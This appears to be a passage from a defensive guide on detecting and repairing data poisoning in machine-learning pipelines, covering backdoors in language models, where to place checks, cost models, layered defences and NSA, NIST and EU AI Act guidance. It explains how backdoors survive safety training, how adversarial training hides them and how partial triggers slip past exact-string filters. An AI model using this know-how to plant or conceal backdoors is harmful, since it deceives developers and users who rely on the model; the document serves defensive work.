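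Further fine-tuning on clean data costs much less than a new pretraining run, and ordinary instruction tuning weakens some kinds of poison, but the unwanted behaviour can remain. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Hubinger and colleagues in which a backdoor could survive later safety training on clean data. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that in the same research, adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, made backdoors harder to detect. A developer who checks such a repair only with ordinary prompts may wrongly conclude that it worked, because the model may still misbehave on other prompts.

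Editing the model directly is an alternative, but the part of a model that reveals a trigger may not be the part that produces the behaviour. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the scan had examined, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. A different edit, built from the trigger token the scan had found, removed the backdoor. In another model, the backdoor no longer worked but the scan still found its trigger, so the scan can't be used to confirm a repair.

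*LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar separation between detection and control in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while suppressing other features could prevent it. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove such behavior completely without harming normal performance.

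While a repair is under way, a developer who knows the trigger can block requests that contain it. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that incomplete triggers often work too. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. A scanner therefore doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, but a filter for the exact string will let working variants through.

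## Choosing where the checks go

Repairs to a trained model are unreliable, which is a reason to catch manipulated data before training. But an early check cannot detect manipulation that happens later in the pipeline, and processing may destroy the evidence before a late check runs.

### Before or after labelling and enrichment

A check that runs when data arrives can examine the original pixels or wording, the file's metadata and the account that supplied it. Later steps can remove this evidence. Resizing a photograph breaks the signature in its content credentials, and paraphrasing a page removes most trigger strings. But nobody has labelled the item when it arrives, so this check can't catch a false label.

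After labelling, software or a reviewer can compare the item with its label. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, notes that using both the item and its label can make poisoned items easier to detect. The comparison helps most when the label doesn't match the item. *Mendata* (2023) points out that detectors relying on incorrect labels don't work against clean-label attacks, in which poisoned items have correct labels.

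A late check also has less to catch if earlier processing has weakened the poison. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) found that data augmentation (training on altered copies of the data) could weaken backdoors and other attacks without making the model less accurate. That result is old, so a developer would have to test whether it holds for a current model.

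The order of the steps also affects how much compute they take. A check that ran before Dolma 3's rules and language filters would process 6.5 times as many documents as one that ran after them. It usually makes sense to run the filters that need little compute first, then run a more compute-intensive check, such as a language model judge, on the documents that remain.

Running the same filter before and after enrichment doubles its computation and, if the errors are independent, raises a false positive rate of 1% to almost 2%. The second run is worthwhile if enrichment has changed what the filter measures. For example, when a language model paraphrases a page, the model being trained will learn from the paraphrase, which the first run didn't check. Otherwise, the second check should test something different, such as whether a label fits its picture.

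Developers should keep the original data in either case, because they need it to repeat an early check when they learn of a new attack. The NSA recommends signing the original data, having each person who revises it sign the revision, and storing a lasting change, such as a crop, as a new entry. In a 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST suggests protecting datasets with provenance records and integrity attestation after removing suspect items. Signing the data both on arrival and after cleaning is better than signing only the cleaned dataset, because developers can then show what the cleaning changed.

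*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) recommends signing each item together with its label. After that, an attacker can poison only new data, and the developer can return to the last good version. The signature doesn't help if someone altered an item before it was labelled.

The NSA's guidance also tells developers not to store suspicious data, which conflicts with keeping everything. Following this advice literally would destroy evidence that could help trace an attacker. A developer could instead quarantine rejected items where the training program cannot read them, and delete them after a fixed period to limit how much personal information is kept.

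### A simple cost model

An early check has two costs: running it and losing the clean data it discards. In return, it may prevent a fault that would force the developer to retrain the model and might harm users first. A rough estimate of the saving is:

*saving = p × d × [T + (1 − t) × H]*

Here *p* is the chance that the data contains an attack that would work, and *d* is the chance that the early check stops it. *T* is the cost of retraining, *t* is the chance that tests before release find the fault, and *H* is the cost of the harm if they don't. The check is worthwhile if the saving exceeds its two costs.

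The formula assumes that somebody eventually finds every fault, that deleting items before training has no downside, and that early and late checks fail independently. *d* also differs from the filter's detection rate, because a filter that detects 90% of poisoned items may stop a small attack completely but not stop a larger one at all.

The table uses invented figures: *p* is 2%, *d* is 50% and *H* is $2 million. Suppose the early check costs $10,000, including the value of the lost data.

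| Model and fault | Cost of retraining | Chance that tests find the fault | Saving from the early check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier, one class fails | $2,000 | 95% | $1,020 |
| Small classifier, backdoor | $2,000 | 10% | $18,020 |
| Large language model, widespread fault | $5 million | 95% | $51,000 |
| Large language model, backdoor | $5 million | 10% | $68,000 |

The early check loses money only in the first row. Cheap retraining is a good reason to rely on late tests only if they can find the fault. For the large model, the cost of retraining justifies the early check even when late tests work well. But a larger model usually needs more data, and checking that data might cost far more than $10,000.

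*p* is the hardest figure to estimate, but a developer can instead calculate how high it would have to be for the check to be worthwhile. That threshold is about 20% in the first row, which is implausibly high for most projects. It is 1.1% in the second row and 0.4% in the third. The developer then only has to judge whether an attack is more likely than the threshold.

The value of lost data also varies. A few thousand ordinary English pages are easy to replace, but the same number in a language with little text online may not be.

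### Data that keeps arriving

A developer who trains once on a fixed dataset only has to run an early check once. If data arrives continuously, the developer has to check every batch, and an unnoticed attack can affect successive versions of the model. The NSA recommends removing suspect data before every training or fine-tuning run, and testing again whenever new data or user feedback enters the model.

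Some tests are too expensive to run every day. Suppose a test costs *C*, attacks get in at a rate of *a* per day, and each day that an attack goes unnoticed costs *h*. If the developer tests every *n* days, an attack will go unnoticed for *n*/2 days on average:

*cost per day = C/n + a × h × n/2*

The average daily cost of testing and unnoticed attacks is lowest when the developer tests every *n* = √(2*C*/(*a* × *h*)) days, where *C* is the cost of a test, *a* is the average number of attacks per day, and *h* is the cost of each day an attack goes unnoticed. If a test costs $500, an attack gets in every 200 days, and each day it goes unnoticed costs $2,000, the developer should test every ten days. If the daily harm were four times as high, the developer should test every five days. If the test sometimes missed an attack, the attack would stay in place longer than calculated here.

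Data collected continuously also changes without any attack, for example when users buy new cameras. According to the NSA, slow changes in a model's performance are more likely to be ordinary drift, and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. The speed of a change is a reasonable first clue, but an attacker can make manipulation look like drift by adding the data slowly.

Retraining to keep up with drift can give an attacker a chance to manipulate the model. NIST describes detectors that protect industrial plants and often retrain on data from the plants' operation. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while a detector is retraining so that it ignores a real attack later. A set of trusted test cases helps because incoming data can't change it, although staff have to update it as conditions change.

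### What extra checks add

Safety engineers use the term "defence in depth" for using several protections, so that some can fail without causing harm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that this approach can make failure much less likely, and that no AI safety technique is reliable enough alone. Each protection adds less if it tends to fail when the others do.

Suppose three checks miss 20%, 50% and 50% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the miss rates multiply:

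*0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05*

Suppose that of 1,000 attacks, 200 get past the first check, 100 of those get past the second, and 50 get past all three. But if the second and third checks miss the same 200 attacks as the first, the combined miss rate stays at 20% and the extra checks add nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much each layer helps. It gives the same rule of multiplying the miss rates, on the condition that the checks miss attacks independently.

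A weak second check that uses different evidence from the first can be more useful than a stronger one that uses the same evidence. If the first check misses 20% of attacks and the second misses 50%, including all those the first missed, the combined miss rate stays at 20%. A second check that misses 70% of attacks, but independently of the first, would reduce it to 14%.

Independent failures are rare even when nobody is attacking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written separately from the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. It also describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues of code written by 12 AI models for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Other research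 it cites found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. Adding a second language model judge may therefore help less than its own detection rate suggests.

An attacker makes the problem worse by looking for items that every check will miss. Li and colleagues' rewritten poison, for example, did well even against quality scorers it was not designed to fool. Miss rates measured on old attacks or accidental errors may be far too low. A better test is to plant harmless examples of several kinds of attack and count how many get past all the checks together.

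*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same distinction between several barriers and independent ones. Pressure relief, oxygen monitoring, ventilation and access control measure or control different things, but each can interrupt the same accident. The equivalent in a data pipeline would be a content filter, a record of sources and a test of the trained model. The paper warns that diversity helps make barriers independent but doesn't guarantee it. For example, relabelling and accuracy tests can both fail if one dishonest vendor supplies the labels for both.

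Different checks can also force an attacker to compromise, because an attack too faint to detect may be weak enough to repair. NIST notes that removing suspect data works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the dataset. An attacker can therefore hide by planting less data, but the attack is then less likely to succeed. *Pick your Poison* (2023) counts a defence as successful if it either detects a backdoored model or repairs it, and finds that judging the two together allows considerably stronger defences.

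More checks also mean more false alarms. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) gives the formula for the false alarm rate of a system that raises an alarm whenever any layer does. With three independent checks that each flag 1% of clean items, the system flags 2.97% of them. Requiring two checks to agree would cut this to 0.03%. But in the earlier example, with independent failures, it would also raise the combined miss rate from 5% to 35%, which is worse than the best check alone. One alarm is enough reason to remove an item from a large web corpus with data to spare, but it may be worth waiting for a second alarm before stopping a training run.

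### The end-to-end argument

A principle in computer networking seems to favour putting most of the effort into a final check. Saltzer, Reed and Clark, in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), illustrate it with copying a file between two computers. The disk may misread the file, software may copy it wrongly, the network may lose part of it, or either computer may crash. Even with a safeguard at every step, the file could still be damaged after passing the last one.

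"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" proposes a simpler way to check a file transfer. The receiving computer reads the copy back from its own disk and computes a checksum, a short number derived from the contents. If the checksum differs from the original's, the program sends the file again. The program needs this final check however reliable the network is, so improving the network only reduces how often it has to retry.

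A failure at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shows the danger of relying on checks along the way. A network there checked data as it passed between gateways, the computers that link local networks, but not while it was inside one. Programmers assumed transmission was reliable. A faulty gateway then swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time corrupted parts of an operating system's source code. The owners had to compare their files with old listings by hand.

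Saltzer and colleagues accept early checks as a way to improve performance. If a network loses one message in 100, a file that needs 100 messages arrives complete only 37% of the time, and one that needs 1,000 almost never does. Catching losses early avoids many wasted attempts. They call the end-to-end argument a guideline, not an absolute rule.

Part of the argument applies directly to machine learning. A developer who filters web pages and then sends them through a captioning or paraphrasing model has the same gap as the MIT network, because something can go wrong after the check. For stored data, the equivalent of the final checksum is checking each file's hash as the training program reads it. Earlier hash checks can still prevent a wasted training run and show where a change occurred.

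The argument fails for the model because there is no correct copy to compare it with, and tests can miss a backdoor. Resending a file usually works because the first error was random, but retraining on the same poisoned data is likely to produce the same fault. The developer has to find and remove the poison first, which depends on originals and records kept from earlier stages, so early checks in a data pipeline do more than improve performance.

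Saltzer and colleagues also warn that a function built into a shared system burdens users who don't need it, and may lack information that only the application has. Filters in a public training corpus have the same problems. A curator who deletes all reader comments protects some developers but deprives others of useful text. Marking the comments instead would let each developer decide whether to keep them.

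### Checks for an insect classifier

Suppose a gardening organisation trains a classifier to identify insects from a photograph and its location. Members of the public upload the photographs, a labelling vendor names the insects, and a captioning model describes each scene. The organisation retrains the classifier every month for a few hundred dollars.

| Manipulation | Checks likely to catch it | Checks likely to miss it |
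|---|---|---|
| False claim: an uploader pastes a Japanese beetle into a picture of a vineyard | Comparison with trap records or an older copy of the picture | Relabelling, hash checks, overall accuracy |
| Flipped label: the vendor calls Japanese beetles ladybirds | Blind relabelling, accuracy for each species | Any check before labelling, hashes recorded after labelling |
| Changed file: an intruder replaces a stored photograph | Hash check when training begins | Any content check that ran before the replacement |
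| Signal spread over many photographs | Records of who uploaded them, comparison with last month's model | Inspection of one photograph at a time |

The last row is the least certain, since Phantom Transfer got past even the dataset-wide filters that Draganov and colleagues tried. Upload records help only if the attacker uses few accounts, and comparing models helps only if the test photographs reveal the change.

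The organisation should keep every original photograph with a hash, the account name and the upload time, because this is cheap and supports all the later checks. An expensive content filter at upload would be harder to justify, because retraining is cheap and a mistaken identification in a gardening app usually does little harm.

Labels deserve more attention because one vendor supplies them all. A random sample would contain few deliberate errors, so the organisation should relabel a sample from each species. The relabellers should see neither the vendor's label nor the caption. Software can compare captions with labels for every photograph, but the captioning model may confuse similar species, so the organisation should relabel mismatched photographs instead of deleting them.

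Before each release, the organisation should measure accuracy for each species on photographs that its own experts have taken and labelled. If the new model fails, the organisation can keep using the old one while it investigates. These tests would probably miss a backdoor, a risk that a gardening app might reasonably accept. If a government used the same classifier to decide which farms to quarantine, a mistake could do far more harm, so stronger checks on uploads could be worthwhile even though the pipeline was the same.

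### Official guidance and law

Official documents cover most of the pipeline but leave the choice of checks largely to developers. The main ones are the NSA's guidance, written with agencies from the UK, Australia and New Zealand; NIST's taxonomy; and two articles of the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the current wording of the article on data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) analyses Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

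| Document | Stages covered | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| NSA guidance | All, from planning to monitoring in use | Which filters to use and how well they must work |
| NIST taxonomy | Before, during and after training, arranged by type of attack | Which defences suit a given system |
| Article 10 | Collection, labelling, enrichment, and training and test data | Which practices are "appropriate" |
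| Article 15 | The system's whole lifecycle | What level of protection is "appropriate" |

The NSA's guidance is the most practical of these. The agency calls filtering a "best-effort endeavor" and says it is impractical for now to prescribe precise methods for web-scale data. It asks suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their data contains nothing *known* to be compromised, which doesn't cover undiscovered attacks. It advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust.

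It suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. That recommendation now looks doubtful, because later results from Souly and colleagues suggest that adding clean data does little against simple backdoors, though it may still help against attacks like Phantom Transfer.

NIST's advice varies with the attacker's aim. For attacks that make a model worse at everything, NIST considers it better to prevent the damage during training than to discover it later. It calls attacks that target a few chosen inputs "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and recommends access controls, data checks and provenance records. For backdoors, it lists ways to clean the data and inspect the model, but warns that researchers designed most of them for image classifiers with fixed triggers.

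Articles 10 and 15 apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices or to evaluate job applicants, so they probably wouldn't cover the insect app. Article 10 requires suitable practices for the origin of data and for labelling, cleaning and enrichment. It also requires datasets to be free of errors "to the best extent possible" and developers to look for bias, but it doesn't mention deliberate manipulation.

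Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Nolte and colleagues explain that the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and that the law allows some remaining risk. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidental errors but only "resilient" to attacks, which they attribute to providers having less control over attackers. A developer who finds a false label often can't tell which standard applies, because accidental and deliberate errors can look identical.

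They also point out that Article 15 mentions organisational measures for robustness but only technical ones for cybersecurity. It is therefore unclear whether the law requires procedures such as blind relabelling or a second person's approval for changes to a dataset. If a system keeps learning in use, Article 15 also requires developers to address feedback loops, in which the system's outputs influence its later inputs.

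The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the current dates for both articles. They apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

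The regulation also lets some systems meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by satisfying conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on digital products. Technical standards are supposed to make the AI Act's general terms more precise. The Commission had set a deadline of April 2025 for them, but according to the 2026 regulation, they are late.
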